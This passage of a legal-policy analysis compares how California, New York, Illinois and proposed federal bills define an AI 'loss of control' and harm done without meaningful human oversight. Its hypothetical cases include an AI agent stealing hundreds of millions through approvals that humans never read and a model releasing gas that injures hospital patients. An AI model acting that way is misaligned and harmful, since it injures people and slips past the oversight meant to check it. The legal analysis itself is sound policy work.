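Some published comparisons obscure these changes. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart by Gluck from the Future of Privacy Forum, paraphrases SB 53's autonomy condition as "no meaningful human intervention". That was New York's wording, and SB 53 also mentions oversight and supervision. For the RAISE Act, the chart gives "limited human intervention", which New York had replaced before the legislature passed the bill.

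A reader of the chart would think that California had chosen "no meaningful" and New York "limited". In fact both had chosen "no meaningful".

The chart also replaces SB 53's four named crimes with "a crime", which would cover others such as arson. It lists loss of property among the results that make a loss of control reportable in California, although the enacted law requires death or bodily injury. A reader might therefore wrongly think the law requires a developer to report the $600 million theft as a loss of control.

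A later version of the chart covers the amended RAISE Act. In it, Gluck correctly describes the two states' definitions as identical but repeats the paraphrase of SB 53, so a reader could conclude that New York's June wording is in both laws, when it is in neither.

### Illinois

Illinois became the third state to adopt the clause when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats SB 53's clause word for word. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* summarizes the signed law and gives the same autonomy condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the whole definition "virtually identical" to those in California and New York.

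The invented cases should therefore have the same results in Illinois as under the other two final laws. But copying a list of crimes into another state's law can change what the list covers. In Illinois, assault means putting someone in reasonable fear of being hit, and actually injuring them is a separate crime, battery. If a model released a gas that injured 60 sleeping hospital patients, the same act by a human might be battery but not assault. A court might still read "assault" in its everyday sense, since lawmakers presumably meant to cover violence as well as threats.

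The Senate-passed text combines duties from the California and New York laws. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, and employees who assess these risks receive special protection, as in California. Unlike either law, the text also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028 to check whether they have complied with their duties on safety frameworks and transparency. An auditor might be the first outsider to examine how a company tests for theft by AI acting without meaningful human supervision.

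WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in support of the bill. OpenAI cited the effort to create a national standard, which is a reason to copy California's law as a whole but does not show that either company had a view on the autonomy condition.

Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced a very different bill in February. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they had published safety protocols and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Its definition closely follows New York's June 2025 version, including the phrase "no meaningful human intervention", but its crime condition is broader because it refers to "negligence" instead of gross negligence.

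In a bill like this, developers benefit from a broad clause. After the theft with unread approvals, the developer would want a court to find that the clerk's approvals were meaningless, because the protection would then apply. The dollar threshold also means that the developer might be liable for a $600 million theft but protected after a $1.2 billion one, because only the larger theft is a critical harm.

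### Congress

The clause also appeared in federal bills, with some changes. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included it in the July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Their version has the same list of crimes as California's, but it drops "supervision" from the autonomy condition, which becomes "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". Dropping the word probably makes little difference, because it is hard to supervise an agent without overseeing it. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), shortens the phrase further to "without meaningful human oversight".

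The more important change is in the part of the definition on weapons, which has no autonomy condition. The sponsors added cyber weapons, which the bill does not define, to the usual chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. They also covered any "not publicly available" help in developing or releasing these weapons. The bill might therefore cover the attack in the power grid case if the hacker had the model write new malware, even though the hacker directed every step. It probably would not cover the attack if the model only ran well-known hacking tools.

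The definition would also have stronger consequences than the state definitions. According to the sponsors' summary, an "imminent" catastrophic risk could lead to an emergency order. The bill counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if it injures nobody, so a developer might have to report the theft by the bank's agent, whatever its size. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, the sponsors presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

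An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have treated the two-day theft differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The developer could not have avoided the threshold by counting Saturday's and Sunday's losses separately.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had announced their plans in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline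 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the state definitions could remain in force beside a federal one.

Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' powers but do not quote their definitions of harm, so their comparison does not show whether the revised FRONTIER Act or the MONITOR Act keeps the clause. They quote similar words from the SAFE AI Act, which uses them for another purpose. The act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

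The state laws treat the absence of meaningful oversight as one element of a disaster that developers must plan for. Under the SAFE AI Act, a company could break the law by failing to provide such oversight, even if no disaster followed. The centre would also have to specify how much oversight it wanted. A California or New York court interpreting its own state's law could consider that official standard but would not be bound by it.

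The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this rule depends on whether anyone intended the action, so a court might not have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed theft. The bank might have trouble using the rule because it chose to run the agent and so may not count as a third party. Depositors who lost money would have a better claim.
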